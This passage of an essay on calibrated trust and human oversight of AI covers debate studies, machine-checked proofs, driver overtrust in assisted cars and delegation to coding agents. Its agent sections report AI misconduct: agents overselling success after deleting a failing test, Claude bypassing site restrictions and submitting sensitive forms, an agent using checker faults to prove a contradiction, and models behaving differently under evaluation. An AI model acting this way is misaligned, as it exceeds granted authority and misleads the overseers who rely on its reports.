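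*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024) acknowledges that the single adviser was easy to beat because it had to argue for the wrong answer half the time. If a real adviser were right 95% of the time, someone who always accepted its answer would outperform Khan's debate judges. In some of that paper's experiments, the model chose which side to argue. The judges, which were weaker language models, followed that choice less often in a debate than with a single adviser. This made them more accurate when the model had chosen wrongly but slightly less accurate when it had chosen correctly. Some of the benefit of debate may therefore come from judges relying less on the model.

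Later studies mostly favour debate when people are the judges, but disagree about whether it helps when language models are:

- *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) tested claims about COVID-19 and found debate more accurate than a single adviser. When a single adviser contradicted judges who held mainstream scientific views, their accuracy fell from 65.5% to 52.6%.
- In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), debate raised human accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. A further gain on related subtopics was well within chance (p = 1.0), although the paper describes it as a transfer of the benefit. Debate did not help weaker AI models that acted as judges.
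- *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) found, by contrast, that debate did help weak language models judge the answers of stronger ones.

*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that in everyday use, a person often has to decide whether to accept one model's answer with no opponent to challenge it. Asking a separate model to criticise the answer could bring them somewhat closer to a debate.

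Khan's judges lacked only information, which a genuine quotation could supply. But someone overseeing a proof or a large program may have all the information and still not follow the argument. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) raises the possibility that both sides' best arguments will sometimes be too complex for the judge, so the debate will end in stalemate.

### Proofs that a machine can check

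Mathematics offers a way to avoid judging the argument. On November 24, 2026, OpenAI released an AI-generated disproof of the polynomial Hirsch conjecture (Kalai, 2026, *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News*). Kalai had once tried to settle the conjecture through an open online collaboration. The conjecture concerns shapes with flat sides in any number of dimensions. It held that the number of edges needed to travel between any two corners can't grow faster than some polynomial in the number of sides and dimensions.

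Huiberts, a specialist in the field, writes in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* that she had not looked at the proof but believed the result because it had a Lean certificate. Lean is a programming language for writing proofs, and its kernel, a small program, checks every step. Her trust is a good example of what Jacovi and colleagues call warranted trust, because a proof with a gap would almost certainly have had no certificate, and she would then have had no reason to believe the result.

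Someone who relies on a verified proof still has to trust the proof checker's kernel and the formal statement of the theorem. *The Equational Theories Project* (2025) explains that a verified proof is mathematically meaningless if the statement or its definitions are written incorrectly. A specialist can usually check a statement far more quickly than a long proof.

*Safety Is $\Pi_1$, Provability Is $\Sigma_1$* (2026) describes several faults in Lean's kernel that AI tools helped to find in 2026 and that Lean's developers then fixed. An OpenAI agent used one of them to produce two separate proofs of a contradiction, from which any statement would follow. An earlier bug elsewhere in Lean let through at least three invalid proofs by a DeepSeek model, according to *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026). That paper recommends a stricter checking tool, which the Lean community has since released.

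*The Industrialization of Noise* (2026), a polemic against automated proof, argues that such bugs show that checking only moves trust to the people who programmed the checker. It does, but this seems better than relying on separate expert readers for each unchecked proof. Thousands of proofs depend on the same kernel, so many people have reason to look for bugs in it, and one repair protects every later proof.

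Certificates also help people decide how much to trust each result. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a catalogue of papers that OpenAI released in October, marks the ones with Lean versions. OpenAI warned that some of the others "could have issues", which gives readers a reason to trust the marked papers more.

A certificate covers only the theorem. Huiberts also reports that the smallest shape in the disproof has 10^(10^19) dimensions, a figure she got from an AI, and that the result has limited practical relevance. The Lean certificate covers neither claim. Most work that people delegate to AI has no exact statement to prove. Even when a program has one, someone must judge whether it describes what the program's users need.

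### When the overseer is the one in error

The reverse danger, rejecting sound work, grows as models improve. For *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) collected 50 unpublished calculations in theoretical physics from specialists, who also supplied the answers. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra got 98% of them right. After the final runs, an automated analysis of the answers showed that two questions did not specify some conventions, so the researchers accepted every convention the models had chosen. A marker who allowed only one answer to those questions could have rejected sound work.

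When an AI and an answer key disagree, the chance that the AI is right depends on how accurate each of them is. Suppose the key is right 96% of the time, the AI is right 98% of the time, and their errors are unrelated. The key alone is wrong in 3.9% of cases (0.98 × 0.04), and the AI alone is wrong in 1.9% (0.02 × 0.96), so the AI is right in about two-thirds of these disagreements. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash scored 54% on the same problems, and a model with that accuracy would be right in about one in twenty.

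An overseer who always sided with the answer key would therefore be sensible with the weaker model but usually wrong with the better one. If developers trained the better model on her verdicts, they would teach it the key's mistakes. Rechecking both answers takes little work when the model and the key rarely disagree, as long as someone is able to do it.

### What the law asks of overseers

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate, overseers must be able to understand the system's capacities and limits, notice anomalies, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to stay aware of what the Act calls automation bias, the tendency to rely on a system automatically or too much. For some biometric identification, two competent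 people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with certain exceptions. The EU has postponed these duties, among others, until December 2027 or later.

Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) examined 41 such policies and argued that they assume abilities people lack. In his view, the evidence suggests that people can't reliably tell when to override an algorithm. Requiring oversight may then make a faulty system look safe and shift blame from the agency that chose it to the employee who approved its output. He would require agencies to show that their form of oversight works before they adopt a system.

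Green's criticism seems to apply most to Article 14's duty on automation bias, since many people who know that chatbots make mistakes still don't check their answers. The power to stop a system is more useful, at least when the system fails obviously. Green's argument is also weaker where overseers have good help, as Khan's judges did. That is a reason to test each oversight arrangement, as Green proposes, but Article 14 doesn't explicitly require anyone to measure how many errors overseers catch.

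Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, want such measurement to be central to researching and deploying language models. They suggest planting errors, comparing how often people rely on a model with how often it is right, and recording whether people check. For writing and programming, they would measure how much of the model's text remains in the user's work. For long conversations, they would track how reliance changes from turn to turn. For personal advice, they would follow up days or weeks later to see whether users achieved their goals. They count it as overreliance when a user relies on the model and misses the goal. This is open to Guo and colleagues' objection that a sensible decision can turn out badly.

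Ibrahim and colleagues answer three objections to their proposal. One is that there is little evidence of widespread harm, and they reply that there are few valid ways to measure it. Another is that the remedy lies in regulation and education, and they reply that regulators need measurements too.

The third objection is that better models will make the problem disappear. The reply is that a better model's errors are harder to detect. This is plausible, but fewer errors may still get through. If a model is wrong 10% of the time and people catch half its errors, 5% of its answers are undetected errors. If a newer model is wrong 1% of the time and people catch none of its errors, the figure is 1%. The reply is stronger if people give the newer model more dangerous work or stop checking altogether.

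Developers could provide some of the evidence Green asks for by running planted-error tests before releasing a model. The planted errors would have to be as convincing as the model's own, or the tests would overstate how well overseers catch errors.

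## Observed behaviour in assisted and driverless cars

Drivers who supervise a car's software are also overseers of AI, but months can pass between errors, and missing one can be fatal. Researchers can observe these drivers fairly well because many cars record where drivers look and which controls they press.

Most cars that can steer themselves only assist the driver. *Partial automation* (Level 2 on the industry's scale) controls steering and speed, but the driver must always watch the road and be ready to take over. *Conditional automation* (Level 3) lets the driver look away until the car signals them to take over. A driverless taxi (Level 4) does all the driving within a set area, with nobody behind the wheel.

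### Why good assistance invites overtrust

A system that often makes errors reminds its driver to watch it, and one that rarely makes them doesn't. Suppose a system meets something it can't handle once in every 10,000 miles, and a driver uses it for 1,000 miles a month. The chance of six months without a failure is

(1 − 1/10,000)^6,000 ≈ 0.55

A system that fails once in a million miles has a 0.99 chance of going six months without a failure. A driver therefore learns little from six clean months about whether the car has this system or a worse one. American drivers have a police-reported crash roughly once in a few hundred thousand miles, so the better system might be safer than they are, while the worse one would be far more dangerous if nobody watched it.

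Improving a system can even make the car and driver less safe together. In an invented example, a system fails every 100 miles and its wary driver misses one failure in 1,000, so a failure gets past them both every 100,000 miles. If a better system fails every 10,000 miles but its relaxed driver misses one failure in five, this happens every 50,000 miles. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates crashes in the US, is worried about the same effect. *Why hands-free systems in self-driving cars aren't actually safer* (Funk, 2026) reports the board's view that hands-free systems are convenient but don't improve safety, because people often rely on them too much and pay more attention to their phones.

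### Losing and regaining trust in a simulator

At Ulm University in Germany, 31 people sat in a simulated Level 3 car and played Tetris while it drove them along a motorway. The researchers paused the drive repeatedly to measure trust on a scale from 1 to 7. When the car reached its limits and prompted people to take over, average trust dipped from 5.5 to 5.3, then returned to 5.5 by the next rating during automated driving. For 16 of the participants, the car also malfunctioned and pulled over. Their trust fell from 5.7 to 5.1 and was back at 5.7 after the car overtook one more vehicle. Trust fell again after a later takeover request and hadn't recovered by the final rating, though the researchers used a longer questionnaire for that rating.

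In a second experiment, some of the 47 participants learned beforehand why malfunctions happen and practised dealing with one. Their trust did not fall significantly when the car malfunctioned, but the trust of unprepared participants did. The groups had only 11 to 13 people each, so the size of the benefit is uncertain.

Trust that recovers quickly may still be poorly calibrated. The simulated course was 23 miles long, and one malfunction in that distance would be a terrible record on a real motorway. Yet shortly before the final takeover request, people who had experienced the malfunction rated their trust at 6.0, about the same as those who hadn't (5.7). The car's safe stop may have reassured them, or they may have cared less about the malfunction because nothing in a simulator could hurt them.

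### A month with Pilot Assist or Autopilot

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), funded by US insurers, and MIT's AgeLab have studied drivers on real roads. IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024) describes two of their studies, which each followed drivers for about a month.

In *Behavior change associated with using partial automation among three samples of drivers*, Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues (2025) studied 29 volunteers who drove a Volvo S90 for a month. The car had Pilot Assist, a partial automation system that requires hands on the wheel. The volunteers ate, groomed themselves and used electronics more often with Pilot Assist on than when driving unassisted. The researchers analysed them in groups of 10, 10 and 9 because the software changed during the research. Two groups became more distracted with Pilot Assist in the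 second half of the month. The third was distracted more than 30% of the time throughout. That group had the newest software, but the researchers had also chosen its members because they drove a lot on highways, so it's unclear why it differed from the other two.

Some drivers may have switched Pilot Assist on because they wanted to eat or use their phones, in which case it didn't cause all the extra distraction. Growing trust seems a better explanation than this for why two groups became more distracted over time, but distraction is a behaviour and doesn't show what the drivers expected of the car.

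In the other study, 14 people who had never used partial automation drove a Tesla Model 3. Its Autopilot system checked their attention only by sensing force on the steering wheel, and displayed a reminder when it sensed none for a short time. Over about 12,000 miles with Autopilot on, the drivers triggered 3,858 warnings, or about one every three miles. From the first week to the fourth, the rate of initial reminders rose by 26%, while the rate at which they escalated to stronger alerts fell by 64%.

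The drivers had learned how the reminders worked, but they weren't paying more attention. Around the time of each reminder, they looked away from the road and had both hands off the wheel more often than before. They also took their hands off again sooner after the reminder stopped. About half the reminders came when a driver already had a hand on the wheel but wasn't moving it enough. These were effectively false alarms and may have taught drivers to treat the reminder as a request to nudge the wheel.

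With 14 drivers, one or two people can strongly affect the averages. Only 72 warnings escalated. Sixteen of those ended with Autopilot locking the driver out for the rest of the trip, and one person accounted for 12 of the 16 lockouts.

### Owners who treat assistance as self-driving

IIHS's *Despite warnings, many people treat partially automated vehicles as self-driving* (2022) reports a survey of about 600 regular users of three partial automation systems, about 200 per system. None of the systems could drive safely without supervision.

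| System | Driver's hands | When the driver steers | Users comfortable treating the car as self-driving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cadillac Super Cruise | Can be off the wheel for long periods | Pauses its own steering | 53% |
| Tesla Autopilot | Must stay on the wheel | Stops its own steering | 42% |
| Nissan/Infiniti ProPILOT Assist | Must stay on the wheel | Continues to help | 12% |

IIHS suspects that marketing contributed to these differences. The name "Autopilot" brings airliners to mind, and television commercials for Super Cruise showed drivers clapping along to a song. But Super Cruise users were the most comfortable, even though that name sounds less capable than "Autopilot", so the name probably isn't the main influence. The owners also differed in age and sex, and people who already want a car to drive itself may choose a hands-free system.

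Experience doesn't seem to have fully corrected these attitudes. Many users said they had needed to take over suddenly when the system did something unexpected, sometimes while they were doing something they shouldn't have been.

A later survey of 1,260 owners suggests that a system's design can affect drivers even when they misunderstand it. IIHS's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged* (2024) reports that owners tended to think their system would keep helping if they steered a little within the lane, whether or not it really would. The owners then watched a video, filmed from the driver's viewpoint, of a car overtaking a pickup truck with a weaving trailer. Those whose systems do share the steering were 48% less likely than other owners to say they would pass the truck without touching the wheel. Their answers may not match what they would do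 on the road. If the result holds, changing how a system responds to drivers may achieve more than explaining the system to them.

### What crash investigations can show

Ford's BlueCruise shares the steering with the driver, but drivers were using it hands-free in two fatal crashes in 2024. NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) attributes both crashes partly to overreliance on the system.

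In San Antonio, a Ford hit a stationary Honda at about 75 mph and killed the Honda's driver. The Honda had been in clear view for about 12 seconds. The Ford had alerted its driver to look at the road 29 seconds and 8 seconds before the crash. He spent most of the last five seconds looking at the screen he was using for navigation, and about one second in total looking at the road. The investigators found that he understood what BlueCruise, Ford's driver-assistance system, could and couldn't do; if they are right, knowing its limits didn't prevent the crash.

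The evidence of overreliance is weaker for the other crash, in Philadelphia, which killed two people. The Ford was travelling at 72 mph in a 45 mph zone. Its driver had probably been using her phone, and the NTSB estimated that her blood alcohol was about twice the legal limit. She might have driven just as badly without BlueCruise. The investigators couldn't interview her or find out how familiar she was with the system.

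Investigations of single crashes also can't show how many equally inattentive drivers got home safely. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US regulator, studied Autopilot more broadly by analysing 467 crashes. In 2024 it reported that in 211 of them, the front of the Tesla hit something that an attentive driver would have had time to avoid or at least hit less hard. It concluded that drivers expected more of Autopilot than it could do. Tesla had recalled about 2 million cars in 2023 to strengthen the system's checks on driver attention, as Claims Journal's *House Democrat Urges US Action Over Sleeping Tesla Drivers* (2026) recounts.

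NHTSA is investigating Full Self-Driving, a Tesla system that does more of the driving but still needs constant supervision. One investigation concerns whether the system can detect poor visibility and warn the driver, and another concerns reports that it has broken traffic laws. Both are mainly about the system's trustworthiness, so their findings would help show how much drivers should trust it, but not how much they do.

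Congressman Raja Krishnamoorthi wrote to the US transportation secretary in September 2026, according to Claims Journal. He cited an NBC News report that had found 43 videos, 17 of them from 2026, of people apparently asleep at the wheel of moving Teslas. People tend to share shocking videos, so these can't show how common the behaviour is. If they are genuine, though, the cars' checks on drivers' attention sometimes fail completely.

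### Courts and product names

In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami found Tesla one-third responsible for a 2019 crash in Florida that killed a young woman, and ordered it to pay about $243 million. The driver had been using Autopilot and was reaching for a phone he had dropped. He testified that he had trusted the technology too much and expected the car to brake for obstacles. Such direct testimony of overtrust is unusual, although a driver in his position has an obvious reason to share the blame. The verdict is not evidence about how other drivers think.

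In December 2025, California's motor vehicle department adopted a judge's finding that Tesla had misled buyers with the terms "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving", and threatened to suspend the company's licence to sell cars in the state. Tesla then stopped using "Autopilot" in its marketing there. It now calls the other system Full Self-Driving (Supervised) (Condon, 2026, *Fed probe suggests Tesla's self-driving feature wasn't to blame in crash*). The new name may help people who are choosing a car, but it is less likely to influence owners who have already had months of smooth driving.

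### A crash that looked like overtrust

In June 2026 a Tesla left a residential street in Katy, Texas, and crashed into a house at more than 70 mph, killing a 76-year-old woman. According to the NTSB's preliminary report, *Passenger Vehicle Collision with Residence* (2026), published in July, data from the car indicated that the driver had overridden Full Self-Driving by pressing the accelerator all the way down. His phone also contained searches about the system not being aggressive enough, which suggests that he was dissatisfied with how it drove. He had given police a different account, telling them that he had passed out while using Autopilot, according to The Next Web's *The driver who crashed a Tesla into a Texas home*. That account had made the crash sound like another case of a driver leaving too much to the car.

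The override doesn't completely rule out overtrust, because the driver in the Florida case also had his foot on the accelerator, which overrode the car's cruise control, and he still expected the car to brake. The NTSB had not yet determined the probable cause of the house crash when ABC News published *Driver in deadly Tesla crash pressed accelerator to 100% before hitting house* (2026), but the crash shows why it is risky to infer a driver's attitude from the fact that a system was on. In *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, Hill and Parkinson (2026) found three more deadly crashes in federal records that list one of Tesla's systems as engaged. Parts of those records are redacted, which makes it harder to tell what the drivers were doing.

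### Driverless taxis

The main decision for a passenger in a driverless taxi is whether to get in. They have nothing to supervise, so their inattention does no harm.

Waymo, the largest US driverless car service, analysed more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026 and found that its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers, as Fortune reported in November 2026 in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*. The evidence on deaths is thinner. At the average US rate of about 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, human driving would have led to only about three deaths over that distance, too few for a firm comparison.

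Safety can also vary with the type of road. On November 11, 2026, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways after several had entered a construction closure and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo, which says there were no collisions or injuries, then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide. It kept operating on city streets, where it provides more than half a million rides a week. Equal trust in Waymo on both kinds of road would have had poor functional specificity, in Lee and See's terms.

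In a survey that AAA, a motoring organisation, published in early 2025, about six in ten US drivers said they would be afraid to ride in a self-driving vehicle, and only 13% said they would trust one. The survey asked about self-driving vehicles in general, some of which may deserve less trust than Waymo's, so the answers may not show undertrust, even though they seem to when compared with Waymo's record in cities. People can also be afraid of something they know to be fairly safe, as many nervous airline passengers are. Wariness doesn't always stop people from riding either, and nearly everyone in Fink and colleagues' experiment chose the automated vehicle.

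### What calibrated trust would look like on the road

A driver with calibrated trust in an assistance system would expect it to handle most ordinary stretches of motorway but occasionally fail without warning, for example by not braking for a stationary car. If they acted on this, they would watch the road as closely in the sixth month as in the first, and more closely at night or near roadworks. Researchers could test for this by using the driver-monitoring cameras already in many cars to compare how much people watch the road where the system is strong and where it is weak.

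A passenger with calibrated trust in a driverless taxi would be willing to ride where its record is good, be more cautious where the record is short or poor, and reconsider after a recall or a major software update. Passengers can't do this from experience alone. Someone who rode 10 miles a day would cover less than 4,000 miles in a year, far too few to learn how often the cars crash. Passengers would need published crash figures for the kind of road they planned to travel on.

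## Observed delegation to AI agents

Someone supervising an AI agent often sees very little of what it is doing, because it carries out a task in many steps, such as running commands, changing files or filling in forms on websites. People can check a chatbot's answer before acting on it, but they authorize an agent to act before it starts, usually knowing the goal but not the steps.

Suppose a shop owner asks an agent to tidy her customer list and email everyone about a sale, then goes to lunch. The agent might merge two customers who share a name, and she may never notice. If it offers 3,000 people the wrong discount, she will notice, but she can't take the emails back.

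Small risks also add up over a long task. If an agent does something harmful in one step out of 1,000, and a task takes 500 steps, the chance of at least one harmful step is

1 − 0.999^500 ≈ 0.39

assuming the steps are independent. Her trust in each step could be perfectly calibrated, and she could still badly underestimate the risk of leaving the agent to finish the job.

### More automatic approval, and more interruptions

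Most of the evidence on how people delegate to AI agents comes from software developers. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) draws on millions of interactions, many of them with Claude Code, its programming agent. At the time, Claude Code asked users to approve each action by default. People with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%.

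Experienced users also interrupted more. People with around ten sessions stopped Claude in 5% of turns, and more experienced users did so in around 9%. (A turn lasts from when Claude starts working until it finishes, asks a question or the user stops it.)

Growing trust would explain the rise in automatic approval, but on its own it should make people interrupt less. Anthropic attributes both trends to a change in how people supervise. New users review each action in advance, so they rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. This explanation fits both trends better, but the switch to automatic approval probably can't account for the whole rise in interruptions. For it to do so, people would have to interrupt about 21% of turns in automatic sessions and only 1% in the others, assuming that their habits within each mode stayed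 the same and that turns were spread evenly across sessions. Anthropic suggests that experienced users may also take on harder tasks, which need more human input.

Interruptions aren't a reliable sign of distrust. In about a third of them, users supplied missing technical context or corrections, but in 17% they interrupted because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7% they had already got enough help.

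It's also possible that few users changed their behavior. Suppose that of 100 new users, 20 always approve automatically and 80 never do. If all of the first group but only 30 of the second go on to reach 750 sessions, the share who approve automatically rises from 20% to 40% even though no one has changed. The data cover people who signed up after September 19, 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by the time of the report in February had averaged about five a day and is unlikely to be a typical user.

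If trust did grow, the growth may have been justified. Among Anthropic's own staff, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. Anthropic also argues that people give agents less freedom than the agents can handle. It cites an estimate by METR, an organisation that tests AI, that Claude Opus 4.5 could complete tasks that take a person nearly five hours, whereas 99.9% of turns lasted less than about 42 minutes. Anthropic acknowledges that the two figures aren't directly comparable. The METR estimate also assumes a 50% success rate, so it is a poor reason to leave an agent unsupervised when failures have serious consequences.

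### Approving without reading

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission requests for individual actions but reject 39% of whole plans. Anthropic released these figures to support its decision to have an automated check, instead of the user, review actions by default, so it had an interest in showing that manual review works badly.

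Anthropic thinks the 97% approval rate suggests that many people approve requests by reflex. But careful readers would also approve nearly everything if nearly everything were safe, and Anthropic says that most requests probably are. The comparison with plans doesn't show which explanation is right, because people can reject a safe plan when they would rather do the job another way.

In a controlled test, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers who knew only that it was a coding study. Partway through each session, it replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Approving it did not run anything dangerous. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests, a decline much like the one in drivers who get used to driving assistance.

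Real users might do better, since the testers were not working on their own projects and had little to lose. But the testers knew they were being evaluated, which could have made them more careful than usual. If faster workers got through more requests, they would make up more of the group still answering after 50, which may explain some of the decline. The result covers only dangerous commands, so it doesn't show how well the testers distinguished them from safe ones.

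Even so, a reviewer who misses 86% of clearly dangerous commands is a weak safeguard. It is less clear whether such a reviewer overtrusts the agent. Suppose one command in 2,000 is dangerous and each command takes 15 seconds to read properly. A user would spend over eight hours reading for every dangerous command found. That is clearly worthwhile if the worst outcome is the loss of a company's customer records, but not if it is an hour of lost work.

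By mid-2026, 62% of users had at some point turned off permission requests or told Claude Code not to ask again about running commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with the requests off. A user who clicks "don't ask again" approves many later actions at once, including some they haven't thought of.

### Whether an approval was correct

The main weakness of usage records is that they show what people approved but not whether they should have. A developer who studies a command for a minute before approving it and one who approves it without looking are both recorded as giving approval. A session without interruptions could mean that the user was watching closely and saw nothing wrong, or that they weren't watching at all.

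Anthropic came closest to judging approvals when it studied sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. It had a model grade the harm in each session and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Of the flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained an action that the user hadn't explicitly requested and that was at least as serious as deleting rows from a live database. Some of those approvals were presumably mistakes. But flagged sessions are unusual by design, so the figure doesn't measure how often people approve harmful actions in general.

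Records from other companies' agents are even harder to interpret. In the February study, Anthropic examined nearly a million individual actions by agents that its customers had built on its models. A human seemed to be involved in 73% of them, and 0.8%, or about 8,000, seemed irreversible. Claude classified the actions and sometimes detected human involvement where there was none, so 73% is probably too high. Anthropic also couldn't see whether customers reviewed the work later, or whether an alarming action was part of a test.

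Nearly half of those actions were in software engineering, where people can often run the code to see if it works. Mistakes may be much harder to notice in legal research or bookkeeping, so people who delegate that work may develop trust differently.

A more informative study would have experts grade a random sample of approved and rejected actions without knowing what the user had decided. This would measure how well users tell good actions from bad ones, which an approval rate can't.

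### Delegation in experiments

Experimenters can avoid this problem by setting tasks with known correct outcomes. In *Plan-Then-Execute*, He, Demartini and Gadiraju (2025) had 248 people use an agent built on GPT-3.5 for six simulated everyday tasks. The agent wrote a plan and then carried it out. Depending on their group, participants could edit the plan, correct the agent's actions, do both or do neither. The table covers the 63 people who could do neither.

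| Task | Plan | People who trusted the plan | Agent got the task right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange currency | Flawed | 89% | 0% |
| Pay a credit card bill | Flawed | 79% | 78% |
| Book a TV repair | Flawed | 90% | 44% |
| Set alarms | Sound | 94% | 95% |
| Book flights | Sound | 87% | 98% |
| Plan a trip to Japan | Sound | 81% | 6% |

Trust barely varied, while the agent's success rate ranged from 0% to 98%. Lee and See would call this very poor resolution. The currency exchange plan looked orderly and most people trusted it, but it put two transactions into one step, so the agent left one out. The trip plan was fine, but the agent then tended to pick an itinerary that didn't match the request.

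Involving people did not generally make their trust better calibrated, in either the plans or the results. He et al. attribute this to the plausibility of the flawed plans. Their measure of trust in plans is questionable, though, because it treats trusting the trip plan as correct, even though that plan nearly always failed, and trusting the credit card plan as wrong, even though it usually worked. Their separate measure of trust in the results avoids this problem and also showed no benefit.

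Involving users did change the results. Letting people correct the agent's actions raised its success on the trip task from about 5% to over 20%. Letting them edit its plans fixed a few of the currency exchanges but lowered success on the alarm task from about 92% to 78%, because some people introduced errors into correct plans. Current agents are far more capable than this one, which was built on GPT-3.5, so their plans would have fewer flaws to fix, and users' edits would be more likely to make them worse.

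In *AI, Take the Wheel*, Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) compared delegating to an AI with judging its answers. They ran trivia tournaments in which 23 experienced players, in nine teams, chose AI teammates from a pool of 16. In one phase, an AI could buzz in and answer for the team without permission. If the AI was wrong, the team was shut out of that question and could lose points. Teams could respond by muting the AI for the rest of the game. In the other phase, the players agreed on an answer, saw what two AIs suggested and then gave a final answer.

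The players were good at judging answers they could see. When their own answers were right, they kept them 98% of the time, and their accuracy rose from 43% before they saw the suggestions to 82% in their final answers. They seemed worse at deciding when to withdraw authority. Only 9% of muting decisions came at the best moment, and 73% came too late.

The best moment to mute is a harsh standard, however, because Gor and colleagues identified it knowing every question still to come. Eight of the nine teams scored more by muting than they would have by leaving their AIs on, and together the teams got 79% of the greatest possible gain. It's also not certain that they muted too late on the whole. The paper reports that teams muted 3.4 questions too early on average, which can't be right if 73% of the decisions were late and the 18% that were early missed by an average of 9.8 questions.

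These players also heard each wrong answer immediately, whereas someone whose agent has quietly damaged a spreadsheet may not find out for months.

### How far agents deserve the authority

An agent that is very good at finishing tasks can still do things its user never agreed to. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published in October, describes times when Claude took unintended actions on real websites, some of them run by US government agencies. In some cases it worked around a restriction, and in others it submitted a sensitive form it should not have. One model sent a local police department a tip about a homicide, according to IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026).

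Anthropic judged that the cases it had found had minimal real-world impact and notified the agencies involved. Southern (2026) reports in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* that the company has also cut live web access for its internal evaluations.

In Jacovi and colleagues' terms, finishing a task and staying within limits are separate contracts. A long run of finished tasks is good evidence that an agent will finish the next one, but much weaker evidence that it will stay within limits, since most tasks never test those limits. Developers who approve more actions automatically as their projects succeed may be trusting an agent to stay within limits because it has finished its tasks.

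The October report describes examples but doesn't estimate how often they happen. Tests may also make agents look worse than they are in ordinary use. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) found that all six models studied handled warnings, restrictions and obstacles worse in OpenAI's safety evaluations than in comparable real situations. But some of Anthropic's cases came from internal use, so testing can't explain all of them.

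*Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) used records of real programming sessions instead of artificial tests. In a public collection of these records, agents seriously oversold their success in 1.8% of sessions, as judged by a language model. In one session, an agent announced that it had converted a set of software tests after deleting one it had failed to convert. At the 1.8% rate, a user with 750 sessions would encounter about 13 serious cases, and would be unlikely to notice any of them if they approved everything automatically and read only the agent's closing summaries.

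## Surveys of public trust and differences between people and countries

Usage records cover only people who have chosen to use a system, while surveys can also reach people who haven't and let researchers compare countries. But pollsters usually ask about "AI" in general, which one respondent may take to mean a chatbot and another a tool that sorts job applications.

### How many people trust AI

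*Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest survey, conducted for the University of Melbourne and the accountancy firm KPMG. The researchers questioned 48,340 people online in 47 countries between November 2024 and January 2025. Each respondent rated their willingness to trust either generative AI, AI in healthcare, AI in human resources or AI in general on a seven-point scale. More people were willing to trust AI (46%) than unwilling (35%), and 19% were neither. The report's headline figure of 54% "wary" combines those who were unwilling with those who were neither.

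The trust score covers willingness to share personal information with a system as well as willingness to rely on its output. In healthcare, the most trusted use, 52% were willing to trust AI. This somewhat overstates trust in its answers, because 57% would share information with it but only 48% would rely on its output. On separate questions, 65% thought AI was accurate and helpful, and 52% thought it was safe and ethical.

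Other questions can get much more negative answers. *Americans Are Open to AI in Healthcare* (Yam, Kikuchi and Pasquini, 2026) reports a Pew Research Center survey of 3,488 US adults in June 2026, in which 60% were uncomfortable with the use of AI in healthcare tasks such as diagnosis and treatment, and 30% were comfortable. People may be uncomfortable for reasons other than expecting wrong answers, since about half also thought AI would worsen relationships between patients and doctors.

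### What has changed since 2022

Trends are reliable only when pollsters repeat a question. Gillespie and colleagues had asked people in 17 countries some of the same questions in late 2022. The polling company Ipsos has repeated several questions every year, and Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) collects the results. The latest of these surveys covered 23,216 adults in 30 countries in March and April 2025.

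| | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gillespie: willing to rely on AI | 52% | | 43% | |
| Gillespie: see AI as trustworthy | 63% | | 56% | |
| Gillespie: worried about AI | 49% | | 62% | |
| Ipsos: AI products make me nervous | 39% | 52% | 50% | 52% |
| Ipsos: AI products have more benefits than drawbacks | 52% | 54% | 55% | 59% |
| Ipsos: trust companies that use AI to protect my data | | 50% | 47% | 48% |

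Trust fell and worry rose in Gillespie and colleagues' surveys. Nervousness also rose in the Ipsos series, but nearly all of the increase came between 2022 and 2023. A two-point change is weak evidence for Stanford HAI's claim that anxiety is still rising, especially since Ipsos has changed the set of countries it surveys.

The two series differ on AI's benefits. In the Ipsos surveys, the share of people who thought AI products had more benefits than drawbacks rose between 2022 and 2025, by 12 points in Germany, 10 in France and 5 in Britain. Gillespie and colleagues asked whether AI's benefits outweigh its risks, and average agreement fell in all three countries between 2022 and 2024. Ipsos's extra year may explain some of the difference. The wording is another likely reason. Ipsos asked about "products and services", which people may judge by their own experience, while the word "risks"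 in the other survey may bring to mind job losses and faked videos. A person could reasonably become more positive about AI products while becoming more worried about AI's risks.

### Companies, their leaders and regulators

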